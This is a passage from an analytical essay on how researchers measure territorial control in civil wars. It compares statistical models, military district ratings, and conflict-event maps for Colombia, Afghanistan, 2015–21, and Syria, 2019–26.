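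The estimates also bring back the circularity problem if a researcher uses them to test whether control explains violence, because Anders infers control from violence. She leaves out events that the Uppsala program classes as one-sided violence against civilians, but attacks on civilians still enter through the terrorism data. The estimates are safer for studying outcomes other than violence, such as schools or forests.

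### How far each side can travel

Tao, Strandow and colleagues (2016), in *A Hybrid Approach to Modeling Territorial Control in Violent Armed Conflicts*, instead start with places that an armed side holds and calculate how much of the surrounding land it can reach within a given time. They borrowed this method from planners, who use it to work out which homes a fire station can serve.

Walsh, Findley and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, take the starting points from clashes in the Uppsala data. For each clash, they determine who attacked and who held the place when the fighting ended, then grade the place on a five-point scale from full government to full rebel control. They use a computer to extend these estimates outwards, based on roads, terrain and assumptions about how fast armed men travel.

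In the African wars that Tao and colleagues study, few roads are mapped and fighters often leave them. They therefore cover the land between the roads with an artificial network of hexagons, along which simulated fighters can move in any direction, but more slowly than on roads. If trucks travel at 40 kilometres an hour on a road and men on foot at 4, a village 20 kilometres up the road from a garrison is half an hour away, while one 8 kilometres away through the forest is two hours away. If the limit on travel time is one hour, the garrison controls the farther village but not the nearer one.

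This produces maps in which control follows the roads. In the team's map of Liberia in 2003, the government fully controls only a few small areas, and the rebel group MODEL holds the port of Buchanan. Such maps are closer to the Malayan pattern of secure towns and insurgent jungle than maps that draw a circle around each battle.

The method doesn't depend on any theory about terrorism, and it can show more than one rebel group. But someone has to read reports of each clash and decide who won, which Anders considers extremely laborious. The method also treats the ability to reach a village as control over it. A garrison half an hour away may not have enough men to go there, and in Barrancabermeja the paramilitaries could drive into neighbourhoods that the guerrillas still ran.

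### Places without attacks

Most places in most wars have no recorded attacks in a given month. The government may control such a place so firmly that rebels cannot operate there, or the rebels may control it so firmly that the army stays away. Perhaps neither side wants it, or perhaps attacks happened and nobody reported them.

Suppose that several quiet months follow the three months in the worked example, and that quiet months are equally likely under either side's control. A quiet month is then no evidence for either side, but control may have changed in the meantime. The probability of rebel control therefore falls from 0.73 to 0.69 after one quiet month and to 0.56 after six, and it eventually approaches 0.5.

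Anders's full model also makes a quiet month equally likely under full control by either side, at 60 percent, but its transition probabilities favor the government. A cell under full government control has a 37.5 percent chance of remaining so the next month, compared with 25 percent for a cell under full rebel control. Each additional quiet month therefore multiplies the odds of unbroken government control, relative to unbroken rebel control, by 1.5. After a quiet year, unbroken government control is about 86 times as probable as unbroken rebel control, if the two sides were equally likely to hold the cell at the start.

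Anders acknowledges that her Colombian estimates probably understate FARC control in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because she expects little violence in guerrilla strongholds and the model started with no information about where they were. She suggests marking known strongholds as rebel-held at the start in future work. With her transition table, though, that correction would not last. If a cell starts under certain rebel control and then has no recorded attacks for seven months, its most probable history is already that the government took over at the start of those months. The map would therefore gradually lose areas where rebels governed too securely for anyone to attack them.

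This may be why so much of Colombia appears to be under government control. For 2013–16, the average cell scores 0.978 on the scale where 1 is full government control, and at least three-quarters of the yearly scores are exactly 1. The government probably controlled most of the country by then, but the model would give quiet areas similar scores whether or not the government controlled them.

The Nigerian check has the same bias, here as an explicit assumption. When Anders built the ACLED ratings, she assumed that the government controlled any cell that had no violence for six months or no more than one event in the whole decade. Yet she cites a report from May 2018 that Boko Haram was still running roadblocks and collecting "taxes" in parts of Borno state after the government claimed to have driven it out. Such activity doesn't appear in a list of deadly events unless someone is killed.

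Walsh and colleagues acknowledge an equivalent problem in their own maps. They label land with no recorded fighting "uncontested sovereignty", which covers most of the territory, but they say they have little idea how much of a presence the government has there. They propose using other events, such as protests, to find out. Their animated map of Angola from 1989 to 2001 omits 1997 because the Uppsala program did not class the conflict as a civil war that year, even though the UNITA rebels still held land.

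Missing reports make it even harder to interpret an absence of recorded attacks. In *Bayesian Hidden Markov Models for Latent Variable Labeling Assignments in Conflict Research*, Williams, Hermansen and colleagues (2021) warn that the Uppsala data miss events where mobile phone coverage is poor and that larger events are more likely to be reported. Both gaps could make rebels look weaker than they are. If coverage is worst in remote areas that rebels hold, those areas will look quiet, and the model will tend to label them as government-controlled. If journalists report a bomb in a market but not an ambush on a mountain road, the record will contain too much terrorism relative to conventional fighting.

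Their own study uses a hidden Markov model to estimate how violent a country is, not who controls it, and is much stricter about when to treat a lack of recorded violence as peace. They label a week as non-violent in advance only if it is at least 60 days from any recorded battle death and falls within a period of at least two years without one. Such a rule reduces the risk of mistaking a pause in fighting for peace, but it would still not show who controlled the area. That requires evidence about who collects taxes, settles disputes or sleeps in the village.

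### Newer datasets and language models

Much recent work tries to reduce the labor of reading the reports. Weber (2025) combined manual coding with machine learning to produce monthly data on control in Iraq, for a study of how armed groups respond when displaced people move into their territory. For Ukraine, Zhukov built VIINA, which uses a language model to extract events from Ukrainian and Russian news and maps them. Using both countries' media gives some protection against omissions by either side.

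Other researchers look for patterns in events that people have already coded. *STcubeOperator* (2026) presents a visual tool for exploring such data and tries it on about 180,000 ACLED events from Ukraine between February 2022 and February 2025. The tool picked out four regions where territory had changed hands repeatedly: Donbas, Kharkiv, Kherson and Kursk. *Network Dynamics and Spatial Shifts in Civilian Targeting* (2025) uses records of attacks on civilians in Colombia to test whether the municipalities in each armed group's zone of influence form separate clusters or overlap. Attacks can be misleading evidence of control, since the paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja killed people in neighbourhoods they did not control.

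VIINA's model needs new training data for each war. Mandal, Leo and Hurley (2025) tried using very little training data in *Controlled Territory and Conflict Tracking (CONTACT)*. They labelled 20 news articles about the Islamic State in Syria and Iraq, used 15 to adapt two language models and tested them on the other five. For each article the models had to answer five yes-or-no questions: whether it was about military operations, named a location, mentioned military deaths or injuries, mentioned civilian ones, and reported an Islamic State victory.

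One model got 40 percent of the answers right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The other, BLOOMZ-560m, got all of them right after the researchers added definitions of the labels to its instructions. Five articles are far too few to establish that it is reliable, because a model with only a 55 percent chance of getting a whole article right would get all five right about one time in twenty. The test is also weak evidence about today's language models, since BLOOMZ-560m is tiny by current standards and the researchers did most of the work in late 2023.

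The labels are a bigger limitation. None of them records who controls a place, and the closest, an Islamic State victory, would apply both to a town the group now governs and to one it raided and left. A researcher still has to decide how events translate into control, as Anders did with her emission table. Mandal and colleagues also cite research in which language models gave different answers about disputed borders depending on the language of the question, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to decide who holds a territory.

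*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants, But Not Good Independent Annotators* (2025) supports keeping people involved. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) separates how accurately language models code political events from how well they follow the coding rules. The difference would matter for measuring control, because a model that labels a town correctly by recalling the war from its training data, rather than by applying the rule to the article, may fail on next month's news.

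Better coding of news reports improves the data on reported attacks, but it can't recover an attack that nobody reported or show which side holds a valley where nothing happened. This is one reason researchers still use ratings by people on the ground, despite their faults. *Satellite and Mobile Phone Data Reveal How Violence Affects Seasonal Migration* (2025) tracks movement in Afghanistan with some of the most modern data available, but for control it relies on NATO's district ratings from 2018. The researchers knew of no other public measure for their period that changed over time, although *Latent Control*, a personal project from 2021, had applied a hidden Markov model to the whole country.

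## Afghanistan, 2015–21: district counts and a sudden collapse

The NATO ratings behind that study of Afghan migration came from Resolute Support, the American-led mission that trained and advised the Afghan army and police. From late 2015 the mission gave its ratings to the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog, which published them in its quarterly reports. The Afghan government, with its foreign allies, was the incumbent, and the Taliban were the main insurgents. In the last ratings, from October 2018, the government controlled or influenced a little over half of the country's districts, and it fell less than three years later.

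### Five factors and five levels

The mission's commanders judged each of 407 districts on governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications (SIGAR 2018). They gave each district a single level from 1 (insurgent control) to 5 (government control), the reverse of Kalyvas's numbering. The criteria for three of the factors were roughly as follows.

| Level | Governance | Security | Taxes and wages |
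|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Government control | District governor present; government runs everything | Government forces dominant; attacks rare and ineffective | Government collects taxes and pays wages, with little interference |
| 4. Government influence | Governor present; insurgents active but with limited influence | Government forces dominate, but attacks are common | Government taxes and pays; insurgents also tax some areas |
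| 3. Neutral | No governor; limited government | Both sides present in strength; neither can dominate | Both sides tax effectively |
| 2. Insurgent influence | No governor; insurgents active and well supported | Government forces limited; collapse of the district expected | Insurgent taxation dominant; government still pays some wages |
| 1. Insurgent control | No meaningful government presence; insurgents govern | No meaningful government forces | Insurgents control the economy; government supply routes closed |

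For infrastructure, commanders considered who held the key sites, and for communications, whose messages dominated.

The published counts merged levels 4 and 5 into "government control or influence" and levels 1 and 2 into insurgent control or influence, leaving only level 3 as "contested". By that count, 34 percent of districts were contested in October 2018. But 145 of the 219 districts on the government's side were at level 4, where attacks could be common and the Taliban could collect taxes. If "contested" includes every district where both sides had some control, as in Kalyvas's zones 2 to 4, then 321 of the 407 districts, or 79 percent, were contested. The government fully controlled 74 districts and the insurgents 12.

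Commanders had no formula for combining the criteria. They made what SIGAR called a subjective synthesis, so a strong garrison could make up for a missing governor. In May 2017 the mission told SIGAR that it was improving the method by relying more on regional commanders' opinions. Like the advisers in Vietnam, these commanders were partly judging their own side's progress, but they rated much larger areas. The average district covered nearly 1,600 square kilometres and had about 80,000 people, and the mission counted all of them under the district's one rating.

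### Three years of slow decline

| Date | Districts: government | Contested | Insurgent | Population: government | Contested | Insurgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 72% | 21% | 7% | – | – | – |
| August 2016 | 63% | 29% | 8% | 69% | 23% | 9% |
| November 2016 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| October 2017 | 56% | 30% | 14% | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| July 2018 | 56% | 32% | 12% | 65% | 24% | 11% |
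| October 2018 | 54% | 34% | 12% | 64% | 26% | 11% |

(SIGAR had no population figures before August 2016. Government shares by population are higher because the government held the most populous districts.)

Most of the government's losses came in the first year. Between November 2016 and October 2018, its share of districts fell by only 3.5 percentage points. At that rate, the share would have taken almost thirty years to reach zero. The insurgents' share fell slightly after October 2017.

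The same quarter could look steady or alarming, depending on the figure used. In November 2017 General John Nicholson, who commanded the mission, told reporters that population control was roughly the same as in 2016. The government's share was indeed 64 percent in both years, but SIGAR pointed out that the insurgents' share had risen from 8 to 12 percent as the contested share shrank.

### A second count

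The Long War Journal, a publication of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, kept its own map from 2014. The map was based on press reports, information from both governments and Taliban claims, which the journal's editors considered generally exaggerated but mostly accurate about territory. The journal's *Afghanistan watchdog* lists its count beside the mission's ratings for late July 2018.

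| | Resolute Support | Long War Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 226 | 145 |
| Contested | 132 | 199 |
| Taliban or other insurgents | 49 | 52 |

The two counts nearly agree on how many districts the insurgents held. They disagree about where government control ended, partly because they defined it differently. The Long War Journal (2015) called a district contested if the government might hold the district centre but little else. Under the mission's rules, the same district could be at level 4 if the governor was at his desk and the garrison was stronger than any force nearby.

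Definitions can't explain the mission's ratings in Ghazni province. *The New York Times* had identified five districts there whose governments had fled and were running them from elsewhere. In all five, the mission either left its rating unchanged or moved it in the government's favour. It moved Giro, for instance, from "contested" to "government influence", although its criteria for that level included a governor in the district.

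The journal and the mission also disagreed about which districts the insurgents held, even though their totals were similar. The journal put 12 of Ghazni's 19 districts under Taliban control, while the mission counted only one for the insurgents. Outside Ghazni, the journal counted 40 Taliban districts and the mission 48. The mission could find more because it included districts under insurgent influence, whereas the journal counted a district only if the Taliban openly administered it and provided services and security.

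In September 2017 the journal listed only 41 Taliban districts and 118 contested ones, fewer of each than the mission reported the following month. FDD's *Mapping the Fall of Afghanistan* explains that the journal did not consider its picture complete until that November, so some of the later rise in contested districts probably came from more complete data. The journal's count still seems more realistic for the countryside in 2018, because the mission gave too much weight to whoever held the district centre.

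### Why the ratings ended

In January 2018, Resolute Support told SIGAR not to publish the district figures, but it reversed itself in February and called the instruction an error. In March 2019, it told SIGAR that it had stopped making the assessments because they were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander, according to SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019). The Defense Department had already said in January 2019 that the ratings were partly subjective and did not measure the success of its strategy, which was to end the war through negotiations.

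Sixteen months earlier, Nicholson had made it a strategic priority to bring 80 percent of the population under government control by the end of 2019. The share was 63.5 percent in the last rating. Bill Roggio, the journal's editor, told the Marine Corps Times that the military, like most bureaucracies, suppresses data that contradict the story it wants to tell.

A commander trying to support peace talks may have had less use for a district count. But Heather Robinson, who wrote SIGAR's security reports, said in SIGAR's *Operation Oversight* (2019) that a metric usually disappears because something better has replaced it, and this time nothing had. The official accounts also conflicted. Resolute Support said nothing else reported district control to the command, while a military spokesman said the intelligence agencies produced an assessment SIGAR could have. SIGAR said it had not received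 one. The count was a poor measure, but it was dropped without a replacement while it was far short of its target, so it seems to have been dropped more to avoid embarrassment than to improve reporting.

One result was that by 2021 many news organisations relied on the Long War Journal's three-colour map to follow the war.

### April to September 2021

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2020 | The United States and the Taliban sign an agreement in Doha on withdrawing foreign troops |
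| 14 April 2021 | President Joe Biden announces that the remaining US troops will leave by 11 September |
| Mid-April | The journal counts 77 Taliban districts and 194 contested ones |
| May | The final withdrawal begins, and Taliban attacks intensify |
| 27 July | The journal counts 224 Taliban districts and 110 contested ones |
| 6 August | Zaranj, in the south-west, is the first provincial capital to fall |
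| 12–13 August | The Taliban take Herat and Kandahar |
| 14 August | Mazar-e Sharif falls |
| 15 August | President Ashraf Ghani flees, and the Taliban enter Kabul |
| 30 August | The last US troops leave |
| 6 September | The Taliban defeat the last organised resistance, in Panjshir |

The journal's figures for April and July come from RedState's *How Much of Afghanistan Does the Taliban Really Control* (2021). They show that the Taliban gained a net 147 districts in about fifteen weeks, or more than one a day. The number of contested districts fell by only 84 over the same period. Even if the Taliban took all 84, around 60 more must have come from districts that the journal had not classed as contested in April.

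The Taliban takeover is usually said to have been completed on 15 August 2021, the day Kabul fell. By then the Taliban had held more than half the districts for weeks, and they did not take Panjshir until three weeks later. 15 August mattered most to an Afghan official in Kabul, while a farmer in Nawa, the Ghazni district that the journal called a traditional Taliban stronghold, may have noticed little change.

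### Why it went so fast

Commanders rated who held each district but were not asked how long the soldiers there could keep holding it. The soldiers' ability to hold on was declining while the ratings barely changed. Ghani said in January 2019 that about 45,000 members of the security forces had died since September 2014. According to American figures from October 2018, the forces numbered about 309,000, some 43,000 below their authorised size. Most of the casualties that summer happened at checkpoints, and the share was rising while losses on patrol fell, a sign that the army was mostly waiting to be attacked.

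The near-stalemate also depended on foreign help. American aircraft released 6,823 munitions in the first eleven months of 2018, more than five times as many as in all of 2016. The Defense Department said its strategy had slowed gains the Taliban made during US troop reductions between 2011 and 2016. If that was right, another American withdrawal was likely to bring more Taliban gains. Resolute Support treated the flat series as evidence that both sides would see the war as a stalemate and negotiate, but the Taliban could just as well conclude that they only had to wait for the Americans to leave.

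Soldiers could reason the same way. Suppose a garrison commander can surrender on safe terms or fight on. If he fights and the government survives, he gains *G*, perhaps his post and his honour. If he fights and it falls, he loses *L*, perhaps his life. Let *p* be the chance that he thinks the government will survive. He fights on when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

This has the same form as Kalyvas's rule for civilians considering defection. If *L* is three times *G*, the commander will keep fighting only if he puts the government's chances above 75 percent. If news of an American withdrawal lowers his estimate from 80 to 70 percent, he will accept terms, even though his garrison, its ammunition and the villages around it have not changed since the day before.

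His estimate also depends on what other commanders do. In a simple example with ten garrisons, the first commander will surrender once one other has, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who never surrenders because there are only nine others. Nobody goes first, so all ten hold, and a map shows complete government control. If an announcement then makes each commander slightly more pessimistic, so that he needs one fewer surrender before his own, the first gives up at once. That is enough for the second, then the third, until all ten have surrendered. A small change in belief has taken the government from full control to none, and nobody could have predicted this from ratings of who held the ten posts.

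In 2021 many Afghan government posts fell by agreement. Local elders often carried the Taliban's terms to a surrounded garrison, whose men could go home if they left their weapons behind. Each deal gave the Taliban equipment and freed their fighters to move on to the next post, where soldiers who heard the news had another reason to expect defeat. These surrenders also help explain the delay before the cities fell, since soldiers in a provincial capital could watch the surrounding districts fall one after another.

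The order in which the capitals fell suggests the old ratings were a poor guide to when a place would collapse. In October 2017 the mission rated nine of Helmand's 14 districts as under insurgent control or influence, but only two of Jowzjan's 11. The Taliban took Jowzjan's capital, Sheberghan, on 7 August 2021 and Helmand's capital, Lashkar Gah, six days later, after heavy fighting. The ratings were nearly four years old by then, so this is a harsh test. But Lashkar Gah's defenders had fought for years in a province where the insurgents were strong, and anyone going only by the district counts would have expected them to give up first.

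An explanation based on soldiers' expectations is hard to refute afterward, because any outcome can be attributed to what they must have believed. To warn of a collapse, analysts would have needed evidence of those expectations beforehand, such as whether soldiers were getting their pay, whether aircraft still supplied their posts, and whether commanders were already talking to the Taliban.

### Control over people

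Bahiss, Jackson and colleagues (2022) argue instead, in *Rethinking armed group control*, that much of the collapse only looked sudden, because the Taliban already controlled many districts that maps showed as government-held but where officials kept only a minimal presence. The researchers think the maps misled people because armed groups mainly want to control what people do, and holding land is only one way to achieve that.

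The study's main evidence from Afghanistan is 45 interviews from January 2022 with civilians and Taliban commanders and fighters in the northern provinces of Kunduz, Baghlan, Balkh and Takhar. The study also covers Al Shabaab in Somalia and the jihadist coalition JNIM in Mali, based mostly on experts and existing research.

Taxation is their clearest example. To collect *ushr*, a traditional Islamic tax on the harvest, the Taliban only had to visit a village from time to time, and in some places they told people to bring the payment to them. Customs duties were harder to collect because they required permanent checkpoints along the main ring road, and the Taliban began collecting the duties systematically several years later. In Mali, JNIM collects its religious tax on visits to villages and avoids checkpoints, which would reveal its location. Al Shabaab can sometimes use the Somali state's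 financial records to work out how much to tax a company.

A mobile court can also settle a land dispute in a village the government nominally runs, and people who accept its judgement are treating the insurgents as an authority. The Taliban's rules on behaviour varied with their strength. Where their control was weak or contested, they preached in the mosque against certain clothes and haircuts. Once they were firmly in charge, they coerced and humiliated people who skipped prayers or kept forbidden material on their phones. They were often brutal towards anyone who displayed the Republic's flag.

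Bahiss and colleagues sort all this into the spheres of life a group controls (economic, social and political), the practices it uses, such as violence, taxation and courts, and the capacities that make those practices possible. For early warning, they recommend watching above all for changes in the type and level of violence, sudden changes in taxation, and the appearance of insurgent courts.

The timing of the interviews is a weakness, because by January 2022 the Taliban were in power. Their commanders had good reason to claim that they had already been in charge for years, and civilians had reason to agree. The researchers asked people to separate what they had witnessed from what they had heard, and looked for independent confirmation. These checks help to filter out rumours, but they help less when everyone feels safer telling the same story.

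### A replacement for the zones?

In *Rethinking “Control” in civil wars* (2022), the political scientist Paul Staniland picked out the claim that territorial markers mislead as the paper's most interesting point. The claim is a strong criticism of the maps but less damaging to the zone scale, because Kalyvas's rule already took account of secret organisations and night visits. Resolute Support also had criteria for insurgent taxation. Commanders could have recorded a Taliban tax collector in a level 4 district, but that detail was lost in the district's overall level, which was then lost in the government's total.

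Bahiss and colleagues raise a more serious objection to using a single scale that runs from one side's control to the other's. They reject its assumption that one side gains whatever the other loses. A truck driver may pay both the state and the insurgents on the same trip. In Afghanistan, the Taliban left the government and aid agencies to fund schools and clinics, then influenced how those services ran. A village with a working government school could therefore also be under a good deal of Taliban authority, and placing it in the middle of the scale would not show which side did what.

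Race's indicator can accommodate this if each activity gets its own probability. Take an invented village over one harvest season:

| Activity | Chance that the government can do it | Chance that the Taliban can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a tax | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Settle a land dispute | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Keep a school open | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Keep a permanent armed post | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A map based on armed posts would show this village as government-held, and one based on taxes would show it as Taliban-held. Neither map is wrong, but averaging the rows would make the two sides look equal and hide how differently they rule the village. Separate scores preserve that difference. They can also show both sides as strong, or both as weak, at the same activity, which a single scale cannot.

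The dimensions Bahiss and colleagues propose therefore work better as additions to the zone scale than as a replacement for it. They give no rule for how much taxation or obedience amounts to control, and without one the word could cover any influence at all. A gang that extorts money from lorry drivers on one road has some economic power over them, but it doesn't govern the towns they come from. A researcher using the zone scale must at least say whether the other side can still operate. Bahiss and colleagues themselves accept that territorial presence remains important, and their customs example shows that some kinds of rule require keeping men in place.

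Hidden Taliban authority and soldiers' expectations also explain different parts of the 2021 collapse. Hidden authority can explain why a rural district whose governor stayed in a guarded compound fell with little resistance. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall of Mazar-e Sharif. In October 2017 the mission had rated the city and 13 of the other 15 districts in its province as under full government control. Even if the Taliban were taxing some people there by 2021, government soldiers still held the city in early August, and it fell when they stopped fighting.

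## Syria, 2019–26: control maps before and after the government fell

Resolute Support stopped rating Afghan districts more than two years before Kabul fell, so its ratings do not cover the collapse. In Syria, several organisations were still mapping control when President Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. They continued as a new government tried to take over the rest of the country, so their maps can be used to test whether the takeover was complete on that date.

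### How ACLED rates a sub-district

ACLED rates each of Syria's 272 sub-districts once a month. ACLED's *Mapping Territorial Control and Contestation in Syria* (2023) defines a sub-district as controlled if one armed group is militarily dominant there and contested if none is. ACLED also labels controlled sub-districts active or inactive, depending on how much fighting continues there.

The analysts start with recorded events, including battles, shelling, air strikes, roadside bombs, new bases and peaceful handovers of territory. The data begin in 2017, so for earlier control they relied on other organisations' maps and secondary evidence. They apply three tests to each month's events, and a group needs to pass only one. The examples in the table are ACLED's own. HTS is Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist rebel group that was once affiliated with al-Qaeda.

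| Test | An armed group passes if | How the test can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | It made twice as many takeovers that month as all other groups | HTS takes four minor villages in Ehsem, where rival rebels firmly hold nearly 20 main towns |
| Dominance | It took part in two-thirds of the month's conflict events | Three old Islamic State landmines explode in Jarablus, which Turkish-backed rebels have held for years, and nothing else happens |
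| History | It already controlled the place, and the month had unusually few events | The cutoff for "unusually few" can fall below zero |

If no group passes, the sub-district counts as contested, provided it has had at least ten events in the past six months. (ACLED's text at one point treats a place as contested only if the most active group took part in less than a third of events. But it also defines "contested" as the inverse of "controlled", so it probably means two-thirds.)

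Two analysts then review the results, compare their answers and settle any differences. In the examples above, they would reassign Ehsem to the rival rebels and Jarablus to the Turkish-backed ones. They do not review the active and inactive labels.

The map depends heavily on this review, because the tests fail in ordinary situations. ACLED sets the cutoff for "unusually few" events at the average minus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers vary. In its example the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the cutoff is 3. But fighting tends to cluster. If eight of ten sub-districts have no events, one has 10 and one has 40, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation is about 12 and the cutoff is −7. None of the eight quiet sub-districts can pass, although the test is meant to identify places like them. Two groups fighting each other can also both pass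 the dominance test. If the only events are ten battles between them, each group took part in all ten.

The review also means that a contested sub-district on ACLED's map may be one that two sides share or one that a single side holds under bombardment. In ACLED's example, rebels hold Heish while government and Russian forces bombard all ten of its main towns. The calculation assigns Heish to the government, and the analysts change it to contested. In rebel-held Tamanaah, a local ceasefire cuts attacks from 90 a month to 15, and the analysts mark it as rebel-controlled. Kalyvas would put both places in zone 5, with or without the shelling, if government soldiers and agents could not get into either.

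ACLED leaves attacks on civilians out when it rates control, so its ratings are safer to use than Anders's estimates for testing whether control explains such attacks. But it also ignores courts, taxes and other signs of government, so an armed group that quietly taxed villages, as the Taliban did, would hardly affect the ratings.

### Al Bab and Qamishli

The Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, maps control in much smaller units. Its *Syria Map* shows who has held each of 8,099 localities since 2014, with about 30 localities for each of ACLED's sub-districts. It draws on reported events, the media, contacts in Syria and ACLED's own data, so the two maps are not fully independent. The Carter Center's *Analyzing Shifts in Territorial Control within Syria Offers Glimpse of Future Challenges* reports that at least 56 percent of the localities had changed hands by April 2020.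 Nineteen localities had at some point been under each of the four main sides: the government, the opposition, the Kurdish-led forces and the Islamic State.

The two organisations would colour Al Bab, in Aleppo province, differently. Turkish-backed rebels held most of the sub-district and the government held the rest, and the front line between them had seen only a handful of events in six months. ACLED cites it as an example of a place its analysts would mark as contested, despite too few events to meet the formal rule. The Carter Center assigns each town and village to whichever side holds it, so its map would show the sub-district in two colours, with nothing contested. The Carter Center's approach is better for Al Bab, because sovereignty there was segmented and most villagers had to deal with only one side.

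The government and Kurdish-led authorities had jointly run Qamishli, in the north-east, since the start of the war. The Carter Center had a separate category for joint control, but ACLED has none. Under its rule for shared sub-districts, Qamishli would probably count as contested, so ACLED's map would show it in the same colour as a quiet front line.

The Carter Center's "joint control" category does not show how much each side can do. From 2014 to 2016, the Center also had a "ceasefire" category for places where international observers were monitoring a truce. This category shows that the fighting was supposed to have stopped, but not who was in charge.

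### Four quiet years and eleven days

On 5 March 2020, Russia, which backed Assad, and Turkey, which backed some of the rebels, agreed to a ceasefire. Jusoor Center for Studies' *Map of military control across Syria at the end of 2022* reports that the lines between the government, the opposition and the Kurdish-led forces did not move from the end of February 2020 to the end of 2022. This was the longest calm since the war began. The lines then barely moved until late 2024.

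Opposition strongholds had been falling before the ceasefire. The Carter Center wrote in 2020 that, judging by the map, the war seemed to be entering its final stage, but it warned that the conflict was far from over. In the south, which the government had officially controlled for well over a year, armed groups were again attacking army checkpoints.

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by HTS attacked in Aleppo province. Within days they held most of the city of Aleppo, including its airport, according to Security Council Report's *December 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). PolGeoNow's *Syrian Civil War Reignites* (2024) mapped the country on 6 December and still showed areas that the government and Kurdish-led forces held jointly. Assad's government fell two days later, eleven days after the offensive began. On maps drawn once a month, the government goes from holding its capital to holding no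 territory from one map to the next.

As in Afghanistan, the map showed little about whether the government's soldiers would keep fighting, and Assad, like the Afghan government, relied on foreign allies. Arab 48's *تحليل* (2026), an Arabic summary of a *Haaretz* article by the researcher Elizabeth Tsurkov, reports that Syrians she spoke to, including officials, attributed the collapse to Israel's weakening of Iran and its allies since October 2023. They formed these opinions after the event, but a weaker Iran could matter a great deal without changing the colour of any sub-district on the map.

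### Who held what afterwards

The fall of the government also made HTS, the leading insurgent group, the incumbent. On Kalyvas's scale, a village in Idlib that HTS had run for years went from zone 5 to zone 1, even though HTS still ran it. Since 9 December 2024, ACLED has coded most of the former rebel groups as the government of Syria, though it kept the Turkish-backed Syrian National Army separate until 29 January 2025 (ACLED 2025). Some of the sudden change on maps of Syria that winter therefore came from relabeling groups that already held their territory.

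The new government had to negotiate or fight for territory outside the area that Assad had ruled, and it has not taken all of that territory.

| Area | Who held it soon after 8 December 2024 | How control changed | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-backed north | Syrian National Army | By agreement, January 2025 | Government, with weak command over some units |
| Much of Raqqa, parts of Deir ez-Zor | Kurdish-led forces | By fighting, January 2026, then a ceasefire agreement | Government |
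| Hasakah and Kobani | Kurdish-led forces | By agreement, after the government's advance | Merger with the state unfinished |
| Villages west and north of Suwayda city | Druze forces | By fighting, July 2025 | Government |
| Suwayda city | Druze forces | No change | Druze forces, with government troops around them |
| UN buffer zone and nearby land | Israel | Israel moved in as Assad fell | Israel |
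| Mediterranean coast | New government | No change | Government |

The Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), which the United States had backed, held most of the north-east. On 10 March 2025 they agreed to join the new state's institutions by the end of the year, but the EU's asylum agency, EUAA, reports that the two sides missed that deadline. On 6 January 2026 fighting broke out in Aleppo, and the government then captured Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor. A ceasefire on 18 January required SDF members to join the army and police as individuals. After repeated violations of the ceasefire, a second agreement on 30 January let them join as whole brigades.

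The government gained Hasakah partly through fighting elsewhere. The SDF signed the January agreements after losing most of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor in a few weeks. A dataset that sorts transfers of territory into violent and peaceful ones would probably still count Hasakah as peaceful.

On 25 August 2026 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced that the force and the Kurdish-led administration had dissolved after completing their integration into the state (Xinhua, *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution*, 2026). That day could serve as a second completion date. A week later the government was still sending security forces into the centre of Hasakah (Hürriyet Daily News, *Syrian gov’t sends more forces to Hasakah after SDF dissolution*).

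In November the merger was still unfinished. McKeever's *This Week in Northern Syria* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the governor of Hasakah, whom the SDF nominated and Damascus approved, put the formation of new local administrations at 70 percent complete. McKeever adds that the education ministry had approved only two of the eight colleges at the Kurdish-run Rojava University. The women's units had given the interior ministry a list of 1,484 fighters. They said it had agreed to take 800 of them into two battalions, but nobody had taken concrete steps to form these. Abdi had announced the merger's completion in August, but according to McKeever he now expected it to finish by the end of the year.

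About 6,000 former SDF fighters now serve in four army brigades, in Hasakah, Qamishli, Derik and Kobani. Kurdpress' *Turkey calls for accelerating the process of integrating the Syrian Democratic Forces* (2026) reports unresolved questions about their command structure and independence. Turkey wants Damascus to command the brigades in practice, not only to change their name and uniform. Turkey is not neutral, since it considers the SDF an arm of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which fought the Turkish state for decades, but it is right that actual command is what to measure. If ACLED treats these brigades as it treated the former rebels, the north-east will appear in the government's colour whether or not the brigades obey Damascus. A stricter test, in the spirit of Race's indicator, would estimate how likely a brigade in Qamishli is to leave the city when the defence ministry orders it to.

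### Suwayda, the Israeli-held area and the coast

In July 2025 the new government used force in Suwayda, the southern province where most of Syria's Druze live. Its troops took more than 30 Druze villages before Israeli air strikes stopped them, and Druze forces kept the provincial capital. Around 1,700 people died, most of them Druze. Security sources quoted in The National's *Syria sends troops to Sweida front line as Israel moves hardware* (2026) said the government had 3,000 soldiers in the province by late October 2026, about 1,000 of whom had arrived in the previous two weeks. Israel was flying equipment to the Druze militias' side of the front line.

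The division is visible on the road from Suwayda to Damascus, where the Druze armed groups run a checkpoint at Um al-Zaytoun and the government runs another at al-Matouna. In October the armed groups closed the road in both directions, according to Arab News' *Armed groups close Sweida-Damascus highway as US envoy voices concern*, which relies on Syria's state news agency. The division is mostly segmented sovereignty, which a detailed enough map can show. But the map would miss Israel's influence, because Israeli aircraft kept the government out of a city that Israel did not occupy.

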